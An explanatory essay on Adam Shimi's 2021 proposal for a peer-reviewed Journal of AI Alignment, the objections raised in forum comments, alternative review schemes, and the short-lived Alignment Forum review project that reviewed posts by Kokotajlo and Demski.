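# Adam Shimi's 2021 proposal for a journal of AI alignment

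## What Shimi proposed and why

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, an independent researcher, proposed that the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, start its own peer-reviewed journal. He called it the Journal of AI Alignment, or JAA, and posted the idea for discussion on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for technical alignment research. In peer review, other researchers assess a piece of research, usually before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few people who know the subject, they list its faults and suggest fixes, the author revises or replies, and the editor decides whether to accept it.

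According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report, Shimi had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and was moving into alignment. The fund granted him $60,000 for a year of independent research. He later wrote about the epistemology of alignment in the sequence *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*. He also co-wrote *The Compendium* with Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, which describes at length the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence.

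### How alignment researchers published in 2021

Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS accepted some alignment papers, reviewing them alongside other machine learning papers. Researchers also posted manuscripts on arXiv, a preprint server, without waiting for peer review. Much of the rest appeared on the Alignment Forum, which shares accounts and content with the older discussion site LessWrong and lets only approved members post directly. Before publishing in any of these places, researchers who knew others in the field shared drafts with them as Google Docs for comments.

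The people who built the Forum had considered a journal but chose an online forum instead. An entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the launch to 29 October 2018 and quotes their reasoning. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but an online forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Near its third anniversary, the site had several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments (AI Alignment Forum, 2021). That is an average of four or five comments a post, though the average doesn't show how unevenly the comments were distributed, and a comment isn't necessarily a review.

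Much of the serious criticism happened in private. The forum question *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* reported that private drafts on AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of those comments never made it into the finished document, so outside readers never saw the arguments.

An earlier forum post, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, had also suggested a journal and gave reasons for and against it. The reasons in favor were that a journal would make the field more visible and have active safety researchers do the reviewing. It would be free to read, so authors would avoid the ethical discomfort of publishing in closed journals. It could publish rigorous ideas that were too far from the mainstream for other outlets, and it would give researchers a respectable venue that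 helped their careers with less effort. The reasons against were that there were already plenty of journals, preprints were arguably good enough, readers could usually judge an article by reading it, and editing and reviewing would take time from research. A regular list of reviewed preprints might also provide most of the value without a journal.

Commenters on that post anticipated much of what came later. One feared that a journal without standing would make AI safety look like a fringe field. Another suggested an overlay journal, which reviews and lists papers hosted elsewhere, on a server such as arXiv. One participant gave the attempt perhaps a 10 percent chance of success but still thought it worthwhile. Someone replied that a half-hearted attempt could make a serious one harder, because people would be less willing to join a second time. Shimi did not mention this earlier discussion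 in his post.

### The two problems

Shimi's first complaint was that good feedback is hard to get. He thought a paper at a big conference would probably receive useful reviews, but that reviewers there were unlikely to look at it the way an alignment researcher would. He offered this as a guess and asked readers to correct him. He also thought some work would struggle to get into a conference at all, and gave two examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is a conceptual analysis of the case where training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, with a goal that may differ from the one its designers trained it on. *Logical Induction* (2016) is a work of mathematical logic that gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A reviewer who expects a new method and a table of results would therefore find little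 to assess in either paper.

Papers like these could go on arXiv or the Forum, where in Shimi's view deep feedback was rare. In a set of short notes on the Forum, he reported more bluntly that his posts drew no feedback 99 percent of the time, while a Google Doc sent to someone always brought useful remarks. So he had started to publish as late as he could, after collecting every comment he expected to get. He disliked this policy, partly because a newcomer without contacts could not do the same. The figure is plainly rhetorical, and this is only one researcher's experience, but his experience fits the lopsided comment counts described in the question about Google Docs.

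His second complaint was that reviewed alignment research was not collected in one place. Most people found new papers by following particular researchers or reading the Forum, which Shimi thought was a poor way to stay open to new ideas.

Alignment research was indeed scattered across papers and web posts. Shortly before Shimi's post, Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, counted 82 traditionally formatted technical papers from 2020 on the safety of transformative AI. Adding web content such as blog posts brought the total to 161, about half of it from the web. They cautioned that they had gathered the web items haphazardly and that a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. The year after Shimi's post, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 manuscripts from arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment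 Forum, 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, and 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. They sorted the arXiv and Forum items into five clusters by similarity of text. The largest cluster, with 988 items, was the conceptual and mathematical work they labelled "alignment foundations", which is roughly where *Logical Induction* belongs.

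These counts give Shimi's argument only limited support. They show where a text is hosted, and a manuscript on arXiv may well have passed review at a conference too. Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that their arXiv collection had missed recent papers. And a journal would bring scattered work together only if researchers chose to publish in it; otherwise, readers would have one more place to look.

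Shimi argued only that a journal would improve feedback and make research easier to find. He did not claim that it would raise the field's academic standing or help its members get university posts, although the earlier proposal had listed career needs among its reasons. Academic standing became the main issue only in the comments, where several researchers doubted that a new journal would have any prestige.

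### How the JAA would handle a paper

Shimi preferred a journal to a conference because authors can submit to a journal at any time of year and nobody has to organise an in-person meeting.

Shimi based the editorial board on the Forum, whose founders had planned to recruit a moderator from each of the main organisations in the field. The JAA would have one editor from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. Unlike an ordinary journal, it would also ask authors to explain why their research is useful for aligning AI systems and to submit a separate document on the paper's information hazards. These are harms that could come from spreading true information, such as a result that helps someone build a dangerous system.

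An editor would then take charge of the submission and choose the reviewers. Shimi wanted at least one of them to come from another part of alignment research, so that someone who didn't share the author's approach would judge the work. The editor would moderate the exchange between reviewers and authors until the journal accepted or rejected the paper. Everyone's name would be visible throughout. Accepted papers would be free to read, and the reviews would appear next to them.

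Several of these choices address the second complaint as much as the first. Newcomers can read a published review to learn what an informed critic thought of the paper, whereas comments in a private Google Doc are visible only to people with access. Shimi expected the journal to be a good place to send people who wanted an overview of the field. Authors could write for alignment researchers instead of adapting their papers to fit machine learning, and a variety of papers might keep readers from settling on the first approach they encountered. He left several questions open, including how many reviewers a paper would need, what standard it would have to meet, and whether the document on information hazards would be public.

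### The four objections he answered in advance

Shimi knew that a journal would remind readers of what they disliked about academia, and he first addressed publish-or-perish, a career system in which researchers must keep publishing to stay employed, whether or not they have something to say. He replied that employers and funders create that pressure, and that none of the big alignment institutions was explicitly pushing for publication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked mostly on theory, kept its research private by default. *Timeline of AI safety* dates that policy to near the end of 2018. Shimi's reply holds as long as nobody makes jobs or grants depend on papers in the JAA.

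Shimi's condition asks a lot of funders, as his own grant shows. When Adam Gleave assessed the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, his main concern was that Shimi's work in distributed computing had only six citations, though he noted that the papers had appeared in "reasonable conferences", one of them a leading venue. Gleave said he did not know that area well enough to judge the papers, and he relied mainly on his impression of Shimi's recent posts on alignment, especially a literature review he admired. So a funder in this small field could still read the work and decide on its merits, but where Gleave could not judge the work, he looked at citations and venues, as any academic committee would. A journal that reliably picked out good alignment papers would give funders another such signal, and the better it did this, the harder it would be to keep it out of hiring and funding decisions.

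His argument about researchers' time was stronger. He answered the complaint that reviewing takes people away from research by saying that reviewing is part of belonging to a research community. He added that it takes far less time than mentoring a newcomer, that it introduces the reviewer to new ideas and possible collaborators, and that in a culture of review the reviewer's own papers get read in turn. He assumed that no one would be swamped and that the process would run efficiently. If all 161 technical items that Riedel and Deibel listed for 2020, including both papers and web posts, had gone to the JAA and needed two reviewers each, the field would have needed 322 reviews, or roughly one a year for each of the Forum's several hundred contributors. The actual work would be less evenly spread, since only a handful of people can check a proof in a narrow area.

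It is harder to say whether those people would agree to review. In his notes, Shimi described spending a good couple of hours on a colleague's 25-page draft in the same week that he admitted he had left no decent feedback on the Forum for some time. He said the difference was that he felt obliged to help because the colleague had asked him. An editor's request would create the same obligation, which is an argument for a journal over an open comment section. That leaves open what reviewers would get in return. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the founders of a separate venture, still described peer review as under-supplied because individual reviewers have poor incentives.

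Shimi thought authors and reviewers couldn't stay anonymous in a field as small as alignment, so the JAA might as well use open review. In the lab where he took his PhD, people regularly worked out who had written a paper or who was blocking one. By the end he could identify many of his own reviewers, because so few people knew enough to dig into his work. He granted that a named reviewer may be too polite to reject a bad paper by a friend or a well-known researcher, but he trusted the community to point out faults courteously, as it did every day on the Forum.

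This is the weakest of the four replies. A reviewer whose identity is only guessed can still deny writing the review, unlike one who signed it. The Forum is also weak evidence, since Shimi found that his own posts there got almost no response. People who answered the question about private Google Docs said they could share a half-formed thought there without putting it on record for their employer, and they worried less about being wrong. Everyone in a private document can see who wrote each comment, but the public can't read it. This suggests that signing a review deters people less than publishing it does, though the JAA would have required both. The person who had asked the question preferred commenting in public, and found private documents stressful because a poor remark might mean no invitation to the next draft.

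Shimi wanted authors to deal with information hazards before submitting a paper. Anyone who worries that a paper could do harm should not put it anywhere on the internet, he wrote, since pirate sites such as Sci-Hub get around every paywall and a listing in an official-sounding journal would attract the wrong readers anyway. Open access therefore adds no danger of its own, provided that authors recognise a hazard before they submit. But the remark about official-sounding journals counts against publishing borderline work in any journal, a conclusion Shimi did not draw. His approach also leaves the most sensitive research in private documents shared among people who trust each other, without the outside review that the JAA was supposed to bring.

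### What it would take

Shimi listed three tasks the journal would require. First, the community would have to decide how it should function, and he hoped the comments under his post would begin that discussion. Second, someone would have to build a website, a paper template, and a tool for submitting and reviewing papers. He thought one person or a small team could do this in six months to a year, but called the estimate "a bit of a wild guess". The third task was administration, which meant finding new reviewers, dealing with everyone involved and keeping papers moving. He thought this would be a part-time or full-time job. According to the earlier proposal, which was more optimistic, one to three volunteers could probably start such a journal.

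Shimi was keen to help decide how the journal should work and would definitely review for it, but he did not want to spend his time on the website or the administration. He hoped someone with technical or organisational skill would take on those tasks, perhaps with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for the administrative work.

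## The objections in the comments and Shimi's replies

Most of the criticism in the comments on Shimi's post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), came from people who also wanted better feedback. Two of them, whom he called Ryan and Rohin, thought it was too early for a journal. A third, David, doubted a journal would bring any real benefit.

### What a new journal could certify

Ryan thought the main purpose of a journal or conference was certification. Readers take acceptance by a respected venue as evidence that a paper is good and, to a lesser extent, that its field deserves attention. This helps the field grow and helps its researchers' careers. In his view, the conferences NeurIPS and AAAI and the journals JMLR and JAIR had enough prestige to do this for papers on AI safety, but *Futures* and the AGI journal, a specialist outlet for work on artificial general intelligence,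 did not. A new journal would by default start with no more prestige than those two.

Rohin reported what safety researchers said about the AGI journal, which had published some of the field's past work. Some said a paper there was probably not worth reading, and others recommended it for work that couldn't get into "a real conference". This is hearsay about one journal, from people Rohin chose not to name, but the JAA would have needed the same sort of people as authors and readers. Shimi hadn't known about the AGI journal and accepted the point.

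Ryan thought a low-prestige journal could even do damage. He recalled people on Twitter criticising the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which he associated with Judea Pearl, although causal inference was a somewhat more advanced field than AI safety.

Meanwhile, the established venues were growing friendlier to safety work. Several conferences had added a submission keyword like "AI safety and trustworthiness", and authors could now expect reviewers who were, on average, neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. About ten safety papers had appeared in the leading venues in the past year. Their authors would review under the same keyword the next time, so each round would have more sympathetic reviewers. Some work remained very hard to publish. Ryan's examples were *Logical Induction* and AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He also saw pressure on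 authors to do more conventional research. He disliked all this but considered it an acceptable drawback of being in a high-prestige field.

If Ryan was right about the reviewers, a journal could set the field back even if nobody ridiculed it, because an author who sent a paper to the JAA instead of NeurIPS would not join the reviewers at NeurIPS the following year.

He expected the balance of risks and benefits to change in 1.5 to 3 years, which would have been between mid-2022 and early 2024. Shimi told him that the position made sense and asked what exactly would have to change. Ryan replied that he had no guaranteed trigger, but that he would want the following to be mostly true:

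- Researchers publish 3 to 10 times as many AI safety papers a year as causal inference researchers published at the time of his comment.
- About three "highly aligned" tenured professors at top-10 schools want to be editors, along with about three "mostly-aligned" tenured professors who have around 10,000 citations. By "aligned" he presumably meant that they shared the field's aims.
- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other top AI journals. He guessed that the current figure was about 2.
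- There is a chance of more than 20 percent that another group will start a similar but worse journal within the next three years.

The third condition is hard to meet, because 20 great papers that no other venue would publish would have been almost a quarter of the 82 papers Riedel and Deibel listed for 2020. The field would have to grow a lot before such papers could sustain a journal. Ryan's estimate of 2 may be too low, though, because an author who expects a rejection may never write the paper up for a conference. The condition also leaves out papers that conferences accept but review with little attention to alignment, and Shimi wanted better feedback for those too.

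The second condition would require a different editorial board from the one Shimi planned to draw from the big labs. Ryan wanted editors whose academic standing would give the journal academic standing too. Commenters on *Idea*, the earlier proposal, had asked for something similar. One guessed that a safety journal would need the effort of a senior machine learning researcher to become respectable. Another wanted a well-established institution to start the journal, with an experienced scientific editor working full time.

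The fourth condition makes founding a journal partly defensive. Another commenter similarly worried that Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, might start a closed-access journal if nobody founded an open one first. Shimi didn't think Elsevier would find editors or papers, since most people in alignment came from computer science, which had long pushed for open access. That is a reasonable answer about paywalls, but someone could still start a bad open-access journal.

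### The prestige paradox

Another commenter agreed with Ryan about the timing and added an argument that didn't depend on it. Much of the work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the commenter said, came from people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They often chose a topic because it mattered for that risk and because academia had neglected it for lack of prestige. Once a topic gained prestige, these researchers and their funders would typically move elsewhere. A journal would therefore be an attempt to give academic prestige to work that people had taken up because it had none. The commenter saw no easy way around this paradox and thought the energy was better spent on other things. Shimi did not reply.

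The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the description of these researchers is accurate. If a journal made a neglected topic respectable and its first researchers then left, academics would already be working on it, which is what those researchers had wanted. The argument also depends on equating a topic's standing with a paper's quality. A reviewer can confirm that a proof is correct whether or not any university would hire someone to work on the subject.

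It is also doubtful that researchers leave so readily. RyanCarey, a LessWrong user, asked around January 2025 why so many people outside the leading AI companies worked on and funded the same kinds of safety research that the companies were doing. By then this research was no longer very neglected. The comment describes people staying with a topic after others have taken it up, although it is about companies rather than academic prestige.

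People disagreed about how much academia neglected the field. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the EA Forum, counted nine safety-relevant contributions from academia over two decades. A critic replied that the post also mentioned two contributions from the effective altruism community in a single year that seemed more important, which fit poorly with its claim about relative productivity. If the critic was right, researchers of this kind still had plenty of neglected work to do.

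The paradox shows how hard it is for a field to give itself prestige. If a journal's editors, reviewers and readers all come from a field that academia doesn't respect, their approval won't impress a hiring committee. Ryan made a similar argument, which is why he wanted tenured professors as editors. But if alignment researchers keep moving to topics that academia isn't ready for, they will keep producing papers that reviewers at mainstream venues don't know how to assess, and a journal that existed to give feedback would always have papers to review.

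### Isolation and careers

David had decided during earlier discussions that a journal was a bad idea. He said the reason was its lack of benefits, not its downsides. Outlets with robust peer review already existed. Computer scientists also had a quicker system of posting papers on arXiv and presenting them at conferences, which let others build on the work immediately. Articles in traditional journals were often a year or more out of date when they appeared.

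He also saw drawbacks. A separate journal might further isolate the field from mainstream AI research. It would also probably make mainstream academic careers harder for safety researchers, because publishing in narrow journals doesn't help on most measures of academic prestige. A commenter named Daniel agreed with both points.

Shimi didn't think the delay mattered much. In small subfields that use arXiv heavily, everyone has already read a paper by the time of the conference, so he saw no harm in a journal also publishing papers people had already read. He also thought a journal could move faster than most, for instance by giving reviewers less than two months, since they all write their reviews in the last week.

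On careers, Shimi explained that computer scientists usually publish a preprint first, then a conference paper, then a journal article. In the hiring processes he knew of, basically only the conference papers counted, though there was perhaps a check that the candidate had at least one journal article. The JAA could accept extended versions of papers that NeurIPS had already taken, so authors wouldn't have to choose between the two. Daniel wrote that this mostly addressed his worries. This arrangement would also protect the supply of sympathetic reviewers that Ryan was counting on, since authors would still submit to conferences first.

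This reply works well for papers that a conference will accept, but Shimi had proposed the journal largely for papers that are hard to publish, such as *Logical Induction*. Such a paper might have no conference version to extend, and by Shimi's account of hiring, a journal article alone would do little for its author's career. Some people have this problem with all their alignment work. One participant in a later discussion under the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* had nothing to share that would fit at a machine learning conference. The JAA could have reviewed that person's work, but it probably wouldn't have helped them get a job.

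David worried that a journal would make the field more isolated, but this can happen without one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young safety researchers train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field. A journal might have reduced this isolation a little if some of the reviewers had come from outside the field, but Shimi wanted the "outside view" to come from another part of alignment research.

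The alternative, rewriting alignment work for a wider academic audience, takes time. Davidmanheim, in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, argued that many people in AI safety had wrongly ignored the benefits of academic credentials because the drawbacks were so obvious. Davidmanheim and Issa Rice had turned one blog post into a paper. Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion, and Davidmanheim spent perhaps another 20 to 60. The original post had taken Rice fewer than 20 hours to write, not counting most of the reading and thinking. Davidmanheim thought the extra text, figures and citations improved the paper, but the more scholarly style and the struggle to fix the page margins did not. A journal for alignment researchers could have spared them the change of style, but they would still have had to do most of the useful work.

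### Whether peer review gives deep feedback

One commenter, who had published a few physics papers, was surprised that Shimi expected deep feedback from peer review. The only useful thing a reviewer had ever done for them was point out a typo in an equation. They considered the rest gatekeeping, and other physicists seemed to have had the same experience. David, who had published in journals for narrow areas such as *Health Security*, also found it far-fetched that a journal would provide deeper or more specific reviews than the feedback he got on his AI safety ideas.

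Other people had better experiences with peer review. A commenter on *Idea* had published in mathematics, and reviewers had pointed out related work that none of the coauthors knew about. Another commenter there pointed out that reviewers are obliged to look for every error, whereas readers just ignore a weak preprint, so its author never finds out what is wrong with it. These are all anecdotes from different fields, and none describes alignment researchers reviewing each other for a journal.

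Shimi mostly agreed with David that a journal's reviews would be about as good as the comments in private Google Docs, or a little worse. But outsiders had to guess how well others had checked a paper from whom the author thanked, which Shimi called "ridiculously roundabout". Researchers without the right contacts got no such comments. An open journal would review their work and let everyone read the reviews.

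He still thought comments on the Forum were rarely as useful as a proper review. The most useful feedback he had seen there recently was a review of a paper by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, and it had come from a peer-review process on LessWrong. David was judging journals by the comments he received himself, but Shimi was thinking of people who received none, for whom even a mediocre review would be an improvement.

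The physicist later moved towards Shimi's position, after others had said that peer review sometimes works well. The physicist could also imagine putting more effort into a paper after being asked directly to review it than into commenting on a blog post or a talk.

The same commenter questioned Shimi's remark that the Forum was not the best place for openness to new ideas, since a journal would hardly have a lower bar for publication. The commenter did grant that a second place to publish would add variety. About a year after the post, Shimi replied that the Forum favoured a certain style of alignment research, and that someone who read only the Forum would miss much of the work from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

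### Alternatives to an ordinary journal

David also disputed that a journal would give newcomers a good overview of the field, arguing that textbooks and non-technical introductions usually do this better. Daniel suggested writing a textbook, a compilation or an encyclopedia instead, none of which would stop authors from publishing the same work in ordinary journals. Shimi replied that he meant an overview of the latest research, which textbooks basically never contain.

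He also thought alignment wasn't ready for a textbook because researchers didn't agree on the fundamentals. A book on embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, would have different opening chapters from a book on how machines learn people's preferences. A single textbook would either leave out large parts of the field or read like a list of approaches. Kaj, another commenter, answered that such lists are standard in many fields. His undergraduate psychology textbooks would present three mutually exclusive theories of one phenomenon, with compelling evidence for each, then do the same for another phenomenon on the next page.

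Shimi granted this but said his main objection was that textbooks present fairly well-established ideas, and alignment had very few of them. He offered to change his mind if someone could give an example of what belonged in the book, but no one in the thread did. Another commenter proposed a separate book for each major approach, or a book that openly covered only part of the field, and argued that trying to write one would help people gain the perspective Shimi thought they lacked. Even a good textbook would have addressed only his complaint about scattered research, since textbooks don't provide feedback on new papers.

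An overlay journal, which reviews papers hosted elsewhere, would still provide feedback but take less work to run. David opposed a journal but strongly preferred this form if anyone went ahead. Shimi hadn't thought of it and was enthusiastic, because it might remove the need for a full-time administrator. An overlay journal would also limit the damage if it failed, because the articles would still be on arXiv, as a commenter on *Idea* had noted. It wouldn't help with Ryan's objection, because a new overlay journal has no more prestige than any other new journal.

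Another commenter, who thought traditional journals created bad incentives, recommended the new model at eLife, a life sciences journal. As the commenter described it, eLife reviews only work that is already public as a preprint, publishes the reviews, and then picks out the best articles. For alignment, posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum could count as preprints. Shimi also wanted to publish reviews, but only alongside accepted papers. Under the eLife model, readers could learn from the reviews of weaker papers too. The commenter warned that publishing reviews raises the standard reviewers have to meet, which could make them harder to recruit.

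*Proposal*, an EA Forum post about alternatives to academic journals, goes further by separating reviewing from journals altogether. Reviewers would rate work on existing platforms, and a grant would pay them and the editors. Its author wanted to join a team that would put this into practice, but wasn't sure of having time to lead one.

In a comment on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, one supporter of the journal made a practical suggestion for speeding up reviews. Reviewers put the job off for weeks or months, the commenter wrote, partly because there is no limit to how long a review can take. An editor could book two hours in their calendars instead of sending them a manuscript and a deadline. In that time, the reviewers would join a call or a group chat, read the paper, clear up each other's confusions and try to finish the review. Shimi liked the idea. He had considered giving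 people two weeks, which he thought "might be a bit hardcore". Two hours might be enough for a short conceptual paper, but hardly for checking a long proof, and the reviewers would all have to be free at the same time.

Two other commenters offered to help with the journal, and one of them had co-authored three academic articles on alignment. Shimi thanked that commenter and repeated that he didn't plan to make the journal himself.

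## The review project with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret

### Tokens for reviews

In a comment on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, Shimi also proposed a fallback in case a journal was premature. Members of the Alignment Forum would review each other's posts there, giving authors feedback without any risk to academic careers. Reviewers would sign up, and authors would each spend a token to get a review.

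Suppose a newcomer has no tokens and knows nobody who would comment on a draft. She earns a token by writing a distillation, a clear explanation of someone else's research. She spends it on a review of her next post, which an administrator assigns to a volunteer. The volunteer summarises the post, explains its strengths and problems, and suggests new ideas. Once the administrators approve the review, the volunteer gets a token too. The newcomer can earn her next token by reviewing someone else's post. Shimi thought that long-time members could start with a few tokens and that three might buy personal mentorship.

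The scheme only works if reviewers want tokens. Newcomers would, but established researchers who already get plenty of comments in private Google Docs would have little use for tokens, and their reviews would help newcomers most. Shimi expected the incentives to be good enough for people to take part, and thought few members of such a small community would try to game the system.

One commenter told Shimi to distinguish between wanting more feedback and wanting more peer review, which is mainly quality control. The commenter wrote that the feedback that most advances a field is a suggestion to combine one idea with another to get something new, and that people are more likely to offer it in private documents, in comment sections or over coffee at a conference. This objection is stronger against a journal than against the token scheme, since Shimi wanted his reviewers to propose new ideas.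 To avoid distraction, the commenter also went months without reading the Forum, and then had little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post. A direct request for a review might have reached someone like that.

Another suggestion was to pay reviewers with money raised perhaps from the Long-Term Future Fund, which would have given established researchers a reason to take part. Rohin, who saw little benefit in a journal yet, thought the token scheme made sense as a way to give safety researchers, especially new ones, public feedback, and he was interested enough to try it as an experiment.

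### The project of February 2021

Shimi announced a simpler project on 16 February 2021, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review many Forum posts in depth. He admitted that he didn't know how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, he tended to comment on work close to his own, or to write down his own ideas while reading. The three would learn by writing reviews and asking authors and readers whether the reviews were useful. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the page introducing the series, they said they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. They hoped eventually to write guidelines for an official review process on the Forum. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

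Almost any research on the Forum was eligible, including posts about specific risks, when advanced AI might arrive, and ways to align it. The three excluded only posts that clearly weren't research, such as podcast transcripts. They asked readers for suggestions because their own choices would favour topics they were comfortable with.

Several people nominated their own work because it had received little response. Charlie Steiner had never had any feedback on a post about communication and preferences. Gordon Seidoh Worley had summarised a published paper on the Forum and couldn't tell whether readers disagreed with its method, found it too obvious or had some other reason for ignoring it. A user called Jsevillamol had co-written a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, and wanted to know what had gone wrong when readers asked why the authors thought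 it was useful. People who were happy with their feedback had less reason to reply, so these cases don't show how common the problem was, but they are examples of the neglect Shimi had complained about.

John Wentworth wanted a much tougher review. He thought the Forum was good at discussing unfinished ideas and didn't want that to change, but he thought an author who was confident in a claim should be able to say "come at me bro" and have people try hard to refute it. Readers could then put more trust in posts that survived. He offered five of his own posts, including one that claimed to capture everything essential about abstraction. Reviewers could object that a proof failed, that a claim was true but useless, or that his whole approach was wrong. Shimi had a similar review in mind for the Forum. Authors could request it for more polished work, and a tag would show that a post had gone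 through it.

Worley also nominated a research agenda, a plan that sets out problems to work on. Shimi wondered whether anyone could review an agenda, since the reviewable part seemed to be the research behind it. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas but thought they needed different treatment from a specific technical result. He thought early criticism could be useful where an agenda relied on particular assumptions and arguments, but he worried that reviewers would put too much pressure on researchers to choose paths that were clear and easy to justify. The same worry applies to Shimi's JAA, which would have asked every author to explain how a paper helps with alignment.

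### The review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested two of his posts and chose "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" when Shimi asked which mattered more. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 12 OOMs are a trillionfold increase. Kokotajlo imagined what people could do with that much more computing power and the machine learning methods of the time. He thought the result would probably be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

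Kokotajlo built on a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much more computing power transformative AI would need, given what people knew in 2020. Cotra put the chance that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough at 50 percent. Kokotajlo argued that anyone convinced by his scenarios should choose a higher figure. He calculated that with 80 percent and an otherwise similar distribution, the median date for transformative AI would fall in the late 2030s.

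Shimi wrote the *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, and Collman and Perret approved it. The three reviewers summarised the post, judged the argument on its own assumptions, and then asked whether those assumptions were plausible enough for the argument to matter to the field. They found the scenarios worrying and broadly agreed that the scenarios should shift people's estimates. They also complained that Kokotajlo had left important reasoning in his references, so readers had to know it already or work it out for themselves.

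Their main objection was that Kokotajlo had not shown that anyone could get 12 orders of magnitude more computing power soon. Without that, they saw no reason for readers to expect transformative AI sooner, and some readers might even expect it later. From a quick look at Cotra's report, they thought such growth would need hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo wanted an argument that needed no new ideas. They warned prominently that they had not studied the report in full.

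Kokotajlo thanked them and said that he neither assumed nor believed this. He expected nothing close to 12 OOMs anytime soon. He used the large number as an upper limit. If 12 OOMs would almost certainly be enough, then 6 OOMs, which might be within reach, were more likely to be enough too. One of the reviewers reread the post and found that they had read "at" where Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power.

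The reviewer still wasn't persuaded, and asked why showing that a trillion dollars would be enough to make something should change anyone's mind about making it for a million. Kokotajlo compared this to estimating the steel needed for a local bridge. Someone who has no idea whether it will take a hundred tons or a billion can rule out the very large figures after learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should then spread the probability of those figures across all the smaller ones, rather than pile it up just below the limit.

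Another participant used an example with two coins to show why sharing out ruled-out probability in proportion can be wrong. You flip both coins and score 1 if the first lands heads. If the first lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two probabilities in proportion gives 2/3 and 1/3. But you have learned nothing about the first coin, so the correct probabilities are 1/2 each, with all the probability from 3 going to 2. Similarly, someone might think that 4 OOMs would be enough only if a particular approach worked, and Kokotajlo's scenarios might be no evidence about that approach.

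Kokotajlo pointed out that the second coin had also ruled out half the ways of scoring 1, so the example still followed the usual rule of removing what is impossible and rescaling the rest. He granted that his argument's effect depended on what a reader already believed, though he expected most people's estimates to move roughly as he had described. The other participant agreed that the estimate for small increases should rise somewhat, but not in proportion. A reader also challenged a scenario in which a system learns from a vast number of games, because they thought planning in the real world would take much more computing power than Kokotajlo allowed.

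The review's main objection rested partly on a misreading. The discussion that followed was more useful, because Kokotajlo agreed that he had not explained how to spread the probability within the 12 OOMs. Under Shimi's plan for the JAA, reviewers and authors would have had this exchange before the journal published a review. Instead, the review went online with the misreading in it, and readers had to follow a long and sometimes mathematical thread to learn which criticisms still stood.

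### The review of "Learning Normativity"

Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, again with the approval of the other two. It covered Abram Demski's research agenda "Learning Normativity", so it tested Collman's idea that agendas need a different kind of review. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms of correct behaviour from people who follow them imperfectly and can't fully state them. His main example was language, which people learn well without knowing all its rules. A system learning this way couldn't treat any feedback as fully reliable, so it would need feedback about how to interpret feedback, then feedback about that, and so on without end.

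Perret objected to the example of language, arguing that it has no single correct usage for a system to approach, because journalists and novelists follow different norms and even readers of the same genre disagree. A system could surpass people at many separate writing tasks without getting closer to one ideal. He also thought Demski should have moved the last part to another post. It tested a technical proposal based on quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one, and it needed a more specialised audience than the rest. Perret found that Demski had made the case that the open problems were real, but not that solving them was critical for safety, though Demski had added arguments for this in a later post.

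Perret found none of Demski's ways of stopping the endless regress satisfying, but he didn't count that against the document, since its purpose was to set out open problems. He concluded that Demski had described a difficult class of problems in a thought-provoking way. The review was close to what Collman had asked for. Perret checked the assumptions and the main example without demanding a solution, and his advice on what to cut and add was specific enough for Demski to use.

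A commenter on the announcement asked whether the three sought authors' permission, warning that a public review can be painful and might discourage people from posting unfinished work. One of the three replied that reviews should be public but that telling authors beforehand was probably a good policy. The reviewer said they had more or less done so for the first two reviews, by asking people what they wanted reviewed, and should make it a habit. The commenter would have preferred to ask for consent.

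The reply suggests that the three meant to continue, but there is no known third review or set of guidelines. Two reviews would have given them little to base guidelines on. It is unclear when or why the project stopped, and neither Shimi nor Collman seems to have explained it publicly.

### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong already had an annual review, in which users voted on older posts and wrote reviews of them. One reader wanted it to include Shimi's review of Kokotajlo's post. When the site reviewed posts from 2021, a member of its team tried to use the process to work out how to review alignment research. *Review AI Alignment posts* explained that many people wanted more review, but that it was hard to set shared standards when researchers didn't agree on the field's foundations. The post said the annual review could serve as "a good test bed and bandaid". Users had nominated 88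 alignment posts.

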